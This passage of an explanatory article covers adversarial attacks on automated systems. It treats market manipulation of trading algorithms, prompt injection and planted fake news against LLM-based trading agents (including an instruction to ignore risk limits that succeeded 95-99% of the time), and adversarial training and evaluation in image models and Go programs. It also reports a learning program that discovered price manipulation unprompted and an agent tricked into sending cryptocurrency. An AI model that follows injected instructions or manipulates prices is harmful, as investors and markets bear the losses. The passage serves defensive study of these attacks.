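Two Norwegian day traders beat an automated program in a live market without needing gradients or a surrogate model. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. Between November 2007 and March 2008, each independently worked out how a program run by the broker Timber Hill priced three thinly traded shares in Oslo. According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves".

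Norges Høyesterett, Norway's supreme court, described the method in *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). Timber Hill's program, a market maker, raised both its buying and selling prices after every purchase, however few shares had changed hands. The traders bought a large block of shares, made several small purchases to push the price up, and sold everything back at the higher price. They also did the reverse. The method worked only because few other people traded these shares and the whole sequence took a few minutes.

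The indictment listed 42 episodes for one trader and 30 for the other, with gross gains of 243,000 and 156,442 kroner. The traders sometimes lost money. The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms, and on one day the exchange suspended trading in one of the shares.

A district court gave both men suspended prison sentences in 2010. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the supreme court upheld the acquittal in May 2012. The lead judge found that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation, because they gave misleading signals and produced an artificial price. But she held, with some doubt, that the law was not meant to punish the two men. The trades were real and open, market experts considered the practice generally accepted, and the men were too small to do the wider market much harm. They had also exposed an inefficiency, which Timber Hill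 then removed. Another judge, Tønder, agreed that the conduct fit the definition but considered it unlawful.

Spoofers fake supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel before anyone can accept them. The United States outlawed spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Norwegian traders' case was different because their orders went through and they risked being left with the shares. That alone did not make their trades lawful, since the court also held that real trades can be manipulation. A firm should therefore not rely on the law to protect a predictable program.

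Timber Hill's mistake was an extreme form of something normal. In most markets a large trade moves the price by less than several small trades that add up to the same size. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated this with a lasting price change of

$$f(v) = \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}, \qquad 0<\delta<1,$$

for a trade of size $v$. If $\delta$ were zero, every trade would move the price equally, much as Timber Hill's program did. They set $\delta$ to 0.1. A learning program rewarded only for profit discovered how to raise the price with its own purchases and sell at a gain, without being given the formula. It succeeded at moderate volatility. At high volatility, neither it nor a rival method that knew the formula's form could find a profitable manipulation. Besides helping deliberate attackers, this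 means that a firm's own trading program could learn to manipulate prices without anyone intending it.

### Agents that read the news

Attackers can move prices with false news, without access to an exchange. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly plunged. Trading systems built on language models read far more text than earlier programs, and some divide the work among several agents. Analyst agents summarise prices, news and social media, researcher agents produce arguments for and against buying, a trader agent proposes a decision, and a risk manager agent approves or changes it.

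Criminals have already tried to exploit such agents. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2025 incident in which fraudulent prompts reportedly led a trading agent to send 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of its wallet.

An August 2026 study simulated five attacks on a trading system that used language models to decide once a day whether to buy, sell or hold. The tests covered bitcoin and four large technology shares over 61 trading days in early 2026, after the models' training data ended. In two of the attacks, an outsider planted fake articles or hid instructions in social media posts, affecting 10% of the items the system read. The other three required access to an agent's prompt, the text that tells it what to do. An attack counted as successful if it changed the final decision to the attacker's choice on a day when the system would otherwise have decided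 differently.

| Attack | Agent attacked | Success, pushing to sell | Success, pushing to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Instructions hidden in posts | Social media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One-sided persuasion | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Reversed objective | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Order to ignore risk limits | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

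The risk manager in this system also made the final decision, so no later agent could correct it. Its result therefore doesn't show that the role is unusually easy to deceive. The practical lesson is to keep safety checks separate from the authority to decide. When Na and colleagues raised the share of fake news from 10% to 80%, the outsider's success rate rose only from 19% to 31%.

They then compared ways of connecting three analysts. With GPT-4.1 as the main model and a majority vote, attempts to force a sale succeeded only 0.7% of the time through fake news and 1.6% through posts. When a single decision agent read all three analysts' reports instead, the rates were 5.6% and 21.0%.

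The vote did much worse against attempts to force a purchase, which succeeded 44% and 51% of the time. On about 45% of the relevant days, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so one corrupted vote completed the majority. With two corrupted analysts, both kinds of attack succeeded 69% of the time. Attempts to force a purchase succeeded less often, 14% and 28% of the time, when analysts revised their reports after reading one another's. But with Qwen3, another language model, this arrangement was the most vulnerable to fake news that pushed for a sale. With both language models, a single agent did worse against attempts to force a purchase than any of the four team arrangements.

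A changed decision does not always cost money. The attack on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions, but a successful attack's median effect on a \$100,000 portfolio was zero. A decision to sell, for example, does nothing if the system holds no shares. Sustained attacks did more damage, and poisoned news or posts that pushed the voting system to buy wiped out nearly all of its usual 12-percentage-point advantage over simply holding the shares.

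### Which arrangements dampened false posts

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) looked more closely at how agents combine conflicting evidence. The study simulated a system of agents trading Apple shares in November 2021. Three analysts covered social media, news and company accounts, and one or more coordinators merged their reports. The attacker controlled between 15% and 75% of the posts that the social media analyst read.

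Consistently negative posts did much more harm than posts with random opinions, which did little, and the damage depended on the arrangement. The table shows the change in the month's return, in percentage points, averaged over five runs with GPT-4o mini.

| Arrangement | 15% false posts | 45% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
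| Two coordinators who confer | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| One bullish and one bearish coordinator | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators, outliers count for less | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

The last two arrangements were designed as defences. One forces the system to state the case for buying even when most posts are negative. The other has three coordinators with overlapping tasks, and a final agent gives less weight to one coordinator's view if the other two do not share it. In a repeat with a smaller Qwen model, the single agent was again among the worst and these two arrangements were again the best.

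The defences worked in these tests, but the size of their effect is uncertain. Apple's shares rose that month, so acting on negative posts was bound to cost a system money. In a falling market, the same posts might have saved it money. Returns relative to risk improved under attack in both defensive arrangements, probably more because of the short test period than because of the defence. A cautious system that held fewer shares would also show smaller losses.

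Sua and colleagues assumed that the false posts got past any filter. Their attackers followed fixed scripts and did not write posts to exploit how the coordinators merged reports. An attacker who corrupted the news as well as social media would be a much harder test for a rule that discounts outliers, because the honest view could then be the outlier. Na and colleagues mention AutoRedTrader, a 2026 system that improves its misinformation using an agent's reactions, but it targeted a single agent.

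### Defences inside the trading model

The simplest defence is to choose inputs that are expensive to falsify. Many analysts already discard orders at extreme prices, and Goldblum and colleagues' models read only the ten best prices on each side. A model could also give an order less weight the further its price is from the middle. That would remove the advantage of distant orders and push the attacker towards prices that somebody is likely to accept. The model would lose some real information about supply and demand, but Goldblum and colleagues did not test this change, so it's unclear how much accuracy it would lose. Counting only completed trades would not fully solve the problem either, since the Norwegian traders misled Timber Hill's program with completed trades.

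Nehemya and colleagues tried adversarial training. When attacked inputs made up 40% of the retraining data, the model predicted a rise on around 70% of attacked inputs, down from over 90%. Accuracy on normal data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%, which removed about half of the model's advantage over a coin toss. Unlike a real defender, the defender in this test knew the exact pattern of changes and faced an attacker who could not alter it in response.

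In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a trading program in an artificial market. A generator produces price histories from economic indicators such as interest rates. An adversary learns to shift those indicators to hurt the trading program most, while the program learns to trade despite the shifts. On real prices for nine funds from 2021 to 2024, the program earned more on every fund than a version trained with random shifts. On a fund that tracks the S&P 500, its annual return was 12.3%, compared with 7.2% for the other version.

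This is good evidence that training against an adversary can prepare a program for unfamiliar market conditions. It is little evidence that such training protects against false orders or false news, because the adversary could change only the economic background, and only during training. Xia and colleagues did not test the trained program against manipulated inputs.

Detectors are meant to flag manipulation before the trading model acts on it. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, trained one to find spoofing spread over several price levels. Earlier detectors often used only the best price. Because confirmed examples are scarce, they inserted artificial spoofing into one day of Nasdaq data for three shares. The best version caught 95% of the inserted cases, but only 40% of its alarms were correct.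 Spoofing is probably rarer in a real market than in the test data, so a larger share of alarms would be false there. The inserted patterns were also not designed to evade the detector.

Detecting an altered price feed was harder still. Nehemya and colleagues trained two simple detectors on the same pattern the attacker used. One failed to find the altered data, and the other found more of it but raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Both got worse as the weeks passed.

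Comparing prices from several brokers is a more promising check against that attack, because an attacker who controls one feed leaves the others intact. Nehemya and colleagues proposed this check but didn't measure how well it works. They warn that extra feeds cost money and that small timing differences between brokers would cause false mismatches. Comparing feeds also can't catch a false order, because the order is really on the exchange and appears in every honest feed.

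Trading systems need a similar check on where a news story came from. Na and colleagues suggest rating sources and tracing the origin of each item, but they did not test either measure. A trading system could, for example, refuse to act on a dramatic headline until a company statement or a second newsroom's own reporting confirms it. The delay would cost money when the news is true. The confirmation has to be independent, because ten accounts repeating one false story would satisfy a rule that only counts reports.

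## Adversarial training: how it works and how it is measured

Researchers have tried adversarial training on grid detectors and price models, with partial success. The method comes from work on images, where researchers have measured it most carefully.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the data as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as

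$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the change in $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's, choosing weights that keep the average of these worst losses low. If the loss stayed low for every change in $S$, no allowed attack could succeed. For a large network the inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so in practice training uses the worst change that a search can find.

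### A linear example

For a linear model, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs by the weights (2, −1, 0.5), adds the results to get a score, and decides by whether the score is above zero. For the input (1, 0.5, 1), the score is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0.

An attacker who can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$ does most damage by lowering the first and third inputs and raising the second, all by the full $\varepsilon$. In general,

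$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

The absolute values of the weights add up to 3.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the score falls by 1.75, from 2 to 0.25, and the decision does not change. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, it falls by 2.1, to −0.1, and the decision flips.

Adversarial training therefore favours weights whose absolute values have a small sum. The weights (2, 0, 0) would give this example the same score of 2.0, and the decision would stay the same for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. But that model ignores two of its three inputs, which might have helped it classify other examples.

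### One training step

In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single step can miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and never leaves the budget. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples with their correct labels.
2. Move each example to a random point within the budget.
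3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every input value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked examples, using the original labels.

Their main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker could change each one by up to 8, a budget written as 8/255. Training used seven PGD steps of size 2.

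"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether projected gradient descent (PGD) was missing changes to an image that would raise the model's loss much more. It restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses were all similar. The paper concluded that other attacks using gradients would probably not do much better, though the experiment cannot rule out rare changes that raise the loss far more.

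Training with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training, because each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step, and the weight update adds another. Training on one-step attacks would take much less, but Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets the network learned to withstand only the narrow set of changes those attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs until a safeguard prevented this. Over four runs, the safeguarded version reached an average robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a small network. The only method in the comparison that did better took several times as much computation.

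Adversarial training can also fail when the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had produced accurate networks of the same size. A compact detector on a plant controller could fail in the same way.

### Setting the trade-off between accuracy and robustness

The original objective has no setting for how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split the errors a model makes under attack into two parts: inputs that it gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

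$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean data. The second penalises any difference between the model's answers before and after the attack, whether or not they are correct. It needs no labels, so a defender can also apply it to unlabelled data. Raising $1/\lambda$ buys robustness with clean accuracy, as in these CIFAR-10 results for a small network under a 20-step PGD attack:

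| Weight on robustness ($1/\lambda$) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points but adds only 6 under attack.

### Adding synthetic data

Adversarially trained networks are prone to overfitting in which accuracy under attack falls on new images while it keeps improving on the training images. More training data helps, even if it is artificial. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used an existing type of image generator, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, to produce 50 million new images. A large network trained on both the original and generated images reached 93.25% clean accuracy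 and 70.69% robust accuracy, compared with 85.29% and 57.14% for an earlier network of the same design trained without generated images.

Some of that gain came from longer training, because the newer network trained for ten times as many passes. A network of the same design, trained for just as long on 100 million pictures from an older generator, reached 66.11%, so the better pictures probably added several points by themselves.

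This is still the standard recipe. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) starts from the TRADES loss, ten PGD steps and up to 50 million synthetic images. It gets a further improvement by making the classifier's internal representations resemble the image generator's. A grid operator's nearest equivalent to an image generator is a power-flow simulator, which can produce any number of plausible grid states. Its readings would need realistic meter noise, or the detector might learn to tell simulated data from real data.

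### Training on physically possible attacks

Image researchers usually let $S$ contain every change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. That set is too large for a power grid. In the three-bus grid described earlier, the readings are consistent only if $P_{13} = P_{12} + P_{23}$. Suppose a learned detector's loss rises by 3, 1 and 2 for each unit added to $P_{12}$, $P_{13}$ and $P_{23}$ respectively, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

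An image-style attack raises all three readings by 0.1, which adds 0.6 to the loss. It also makes the readings inconsistent by 0.1, so the chi-square value rises to about 33 and the operator's older test detects the attack. The worst change that keeps the readings consistent raises $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ by 0.1 and leaves $P_{23}$ unchanged. It adds only 0.4 to the loss, but the older test doesn't detect it.

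Training on the first attack would reduce the detector's accuracy somewhat to counter a threat that another check already stops. The defender can avoid this by searching over the angle error $c$, as attackers do, so that every candidate has the form $Hc$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $c$ is $H^\top \nabla_z L$, and the budget must still limit the resulting changes to the readings. The rest of the training step stays the same. For a trading model, $S$ would contain only orders at permitted prices that the attacker could afford.

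A smaller $S$ gives less protection if the defender specifies it incorrectly. For example, when a line goes out of service, $H$ changes, so the attacks consistent with the new layout differ from those the detector was trained on.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy counts the test inputs on which every attack tried has failed. A better attack may still succeed on some of them, so the true figure can be lower than the measured one but never higher. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows how much the choice of attack matters:

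| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A paper that reported only the one-step attack would have overstated this network's robustness by at least ten points. Certified defences come with a proof that gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for its networks, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

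### Defences that hid the gradient

The overstatement can be far larger when a defence stops the attack's search from working without making the model any more robust. Suppose a detector first rounds every reading to the nearest megawatt. A tiny change to a reading usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though larger changes can still fool the detector.

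*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven depended on hidden gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the perturbation budgets that the defences' designers had set.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes a different attack for each way a defence can hide the gradient. If the defence included a step like rounding, the attack ran the model normally but computed the gradient as though that step were not there. If the defence added randomness, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. If a long chain of calculations made the gradient vanish or explode, the attack rewrote the problem in other variables. Adversarial training did not hide its gradients,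 and Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defender can check for: a one-step attack beats a repeated one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Another sign is that an attack sometimes fails even with an unlimited budget, which means the attack is faulty. The LSTM price model that Goldblum and colleagues tested showed something like the second sign.

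### AutoAttack and adaptive evaluation

Gradients can also disappear by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a network whose scores were so large that the computed probability of the right class rounded to 1 and the gradient to zero. PGD barely worked on it. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions, and PGD began to succeed.

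AutoAttack, built to avoid such failures, combines four attacks and leaves the tester no settings to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer. The fourth is a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

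Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, because it cannot cover every design.

An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 published defences they studied, although nearly all had already passed adaptive tests by their own designers. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

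Tramèr and colleagues began each evaluation by reading the paper and the code and guessing why the original attacks had failed. They then attacked the whole defence, including any processing of the input, or concentrated on the one component it depended on. They looked for a loss function that rises as the attack gets closer to success, tried several search methods on it, and revised the attack after each failure. Their final attacks were simpler than the designers' own. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, so they argue that nobody can automate this kind of test.

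Riya and colleagues added random padding to grid readings as a defense. An adaptive attacker would counter it by averaging the gradient over many draws of the padding.

### The best benchmark results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and replaces that figure if an adaptive attack finds a lower one. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or on a search while the model is in use, because adaptive attacks often break them. Its leading entries all use adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the best results as of July 2026:

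| Image set | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, larger photographs) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so later methods may do better. All three leaders add a step called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. Their measured accuracy still depends on the attack used. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 leader under a 50-step PGD attack, three points higher than under AutoAttack.

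On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen from about 46% to 75% since 2017, but models still misclassify a quarter of the images under changes that people barely notice. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises scaling studies that suggest a ceiling near 90%.

Adversarial training also helps much larger models. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three related models that answer questions about pictures. Their average scores under attack across four tests were 1.0 without adversarial training, 20.1 with light adversarial training of the image component, and 61.5 with adversarial training at every stage.

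Robust models lose more accuracy on clean inputs than most papers suggest, because the papers rarely report what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of identical design, and the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model of any design is right 99.5% of the time, and the most robust one makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. If a robust model in a control room made extra mistakes like this, some of them would be false alarms.

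### Results on grid and trading models

Adversarial training has been measured much less on critical systems. In the grid studies by Riya and colleagues and by Hoque and colleagues, retraining at most roughly doubled the number of attacks the detectors caught, and they still missed more than a third of attacks. In the trading study by Nehemya and colleagues, the retrained model still gave the attacker's chosen prediction most of the time.

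These gains are real but probably overstated. The single fixed pattern in the trading study is a weaker test than even the one-step attack on images. AutoAttack can't be used on grids without modification, because it would produce readings that violate the grid's physical equations. A comparable test for grids would need several different attack searches, each restricted to readings that satisfy those equations and run again on the retrained detector.

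A detection rate such as the 53% that Hoque and colleagues reached means something different in a control room than on a benchmark, where each image is a separate trial. A grid attacker may have to deceive the system over many snapshots, and a single alarm could expose the attack. But consecutive snapshots are nearly identical, so a change that goes undetected once will usually go undetected again. The chance that ten false snapshots in a row all escape detection could therefore be close to a half, compared with about 0.05% if each were an independent trial.

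## Why adversarial training falls short

The best adversarially trained classifiers still fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and bigger models and more data have lowered that rate only slowly. A grid detector or a price model would face most of the same obstacles, and some that image benchmarks leave out.

### How new attacks beat a defended Go program

A model trained to withstand one set of attacks may have little protection against another. The most thorough test of this used the board game Go, where defence ought to be easy because the best programs play far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs already learn by playing against an opponent.

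KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, picks each move by searching possible continuations using a neural network. Researchers measure this search in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights or gradients. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although amateurs could beat the attacker. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without computer help and beat several top programs.

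Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, including one that KataGo's developers had already begun. From December 2022, the developers started a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions containing such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained program, and the attacker's win rate rose back to 92%. This took 8% of the compute used for the defence.

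Another attacker found a different weakness and won 91% of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from recapturing.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence, training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the new KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each version of KataGo usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds. The last attacker still won most of its games against the last version.

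| KataGo version | Defender's GPU-days | Attacker's GPU-days | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 21,681 | 2,223 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 75% |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | 7,337 | 59% |

These figures come from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the longer version of the paper. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day, and each total includes the compute used to train the earlier networks that the attackers or defenders built on. The attackers needed between 9% and 26% as much compute as the defenders.

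The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of network. That type combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the old design was not the only cause of the weakness. However, the attacker used more than four times as much compute as the new program, which had trained only briefly.

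The defences did make attacks harder to find. One new attacker, trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version, won 81% of games at 512 visits but got stuck at 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had quickly begun to work against deeper search. The defences therefore give partial protection, and more of it to a defender who can run a lot of search.

### Why the lesson did not generalise

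A KataGo developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work. Rings can differ in size, contents, how solidly their stones connect and which neighbouring groups are also in danger, so the number of combinations is enormous. These combinations rarely arise in self-play, and what the program learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well to them. Each attacker finds only one or two of the many remaining gaps. The two-stone giveaway seems to have a similar cause. The repetition rule almost never matters, and the network's predictions in those positions did not change when the developer switched to a different version of it.

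Image classifiers have a milder version of the same problem. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained three classifiers on pictures partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. The classifiers learned to cope with patterns in other shapes but not in other colours.

The best argument for adversarial training is that it could work if the attacker kept learning too. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much compute as defending against them. *GPT-Red* (2026) followed this approach with language models, training an attacker and several defenders against each other. The defenders' resistance to malicious instructions rose fairly steadily on held-out tests, and ended higher than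 when the attacker was frozen. This is encouraging, but a good score on held-out tests is weaker evidence than withstanding a new attacker trained against the finished model, which the Go programs failed to do.

Later work on Go has not settled whether anyone can close the gap. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mixed transformer layers into a conventional network. This cut the original attack's success from 70% to 24% on 24 of its games, but those games were fixed, and a retrained attacker could do better. The KataGo project switched to transformers in August 2026 because they were stronger and more efficient, but the earlier result gives little reason to expect that the switch alone will remove the weakness. Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, lists circular groups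 among the positions that Go programs still struggle with.

For a grid, unusual combinations of line outages are probably the nearest equivalent to rings. Each combination is rare, but there are a great many of them, and a detector may have been trained on almost none.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple argument that robust models must sometimes lose accuracy on clean inputs.

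Suppose a detector has to decide whether a generator has tripped. It receives a status signal that reads +1 for yes and −1 for no, and is right 95% of the time. It also receives readings from 100 sensors, each averaging 0.3 if the generator has tripped and −0.3 if it has not, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single sensor is nearly useless, but averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time.

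An attacker who can move every input by 0.6 can turn each sensor's 0.3 into −0.3, which makes a model that uses the sensors' average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change is too small to turn the status signal from +1 to −1, so a model that uses only that signal is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. This robustness lowers clean accuracy by almost five points.

No cleverer model can avoid the problem. The status signal and the sensors naturally disagree about 5% of the time, and the sensors are then almost always right. A model with 99% clean accuracy can afford to be wrong in at most a fifth of those cases, so it must side with the sensors in the rest. The attacker creates the same kind of disagreement when the status signal is right, and the model cannot tell the difference. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong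 signal is right with probability $p$ and the model's clean error rate is $\delta$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The argument holds only if the attacker can reach all of the weak inputs. If an intruder can move only 20 of the 100 sensors by 0.6 each, the average falls from 0.3 to 0.18, and the model is still right about 96% of the time. That is better than the status signal, so the defender loses no accuracy by using the sensors. Attacks on grids are often closer to this case, where the intruder reaches only some of the sensors.

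It's also unclear how well the example describes real data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured distances between pictures in standard image sets and found that pictures from different classes differ by much more than the change an attacker is usually allowed to make. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those pictures must therefore exist, even if current training does not find it.

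Adversarial training also weakened the Go program KataGo. After nine rounds, it lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it started from, with equal search. Go has no built-in conflict between playing well and resisting attack, since a perfect player would do both. Some of the lost strength therefore seems to come from the training and not from the task. Operators who have to use today's methods still face this problem.

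Robustness also takes more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input variables. Weights learned from one example contain a lot of random error. These errors mostly cancel out on clean inputs, but the damage an attacker can do to a linear model grows with the sum of the absolute weights, and the errors add to that sum. Averaging over more examples shrinks them. Image researchers can generate millions of extra pictures, but a plant that has had four serious faults in ten years can't produce more real examples of them.

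### Slow returns from scale

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. Their best network reached 74% under AutoAttack. Their fitted curves rose slowly and levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people misclassify it too, and its original label is no longer clearly right. In July 2026, the top network on RobustBench was only about one percentage point more accurate than theirs.

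Zimmerli and colleagues looked at scale from another direction in 2025. They tested 36 image models, most of them without adversarial training, on altered pictures that people could still recognise. The changes included overlaid patterns, blur and different artistic styles, with no limit on size. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the success of these attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4. At that rate, cutting an attack's success from 30% to 15% with data alone would take more than 50,000 times as much data. (The two effects overlap, because larger models also tend to train on more data.)

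Careful selection of data sometimes helped more than volume. The best model in the comparison, DINOv2, was trained on a curated collection, and rivals trained on about 155 times as much data did not quite match it. These tests used ready-made changes to the inputs, not changes tailored to each model's weak points, so the trend may not hold against a determined attacker.

Zimmerli and colleagues cite research on language models in which extra compute currently helps the attacker more than the defender at a fixed model size. Larger models benefited more from defensive training, so the balance could eventually shift toward the defender.

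A defender can also use more compute for each decision. In Go, sixteen times as much search reduced the attacker's win rate from 75% to 56% against the May 2024 KataGo, and from 65% to 27% against the December 2023 version. The undefended version still lost 72% of its games even with ten million visits per move. Relays that have to act within milliseconds and fast trading programs cannot make much use of extra compute.

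### A geometric account

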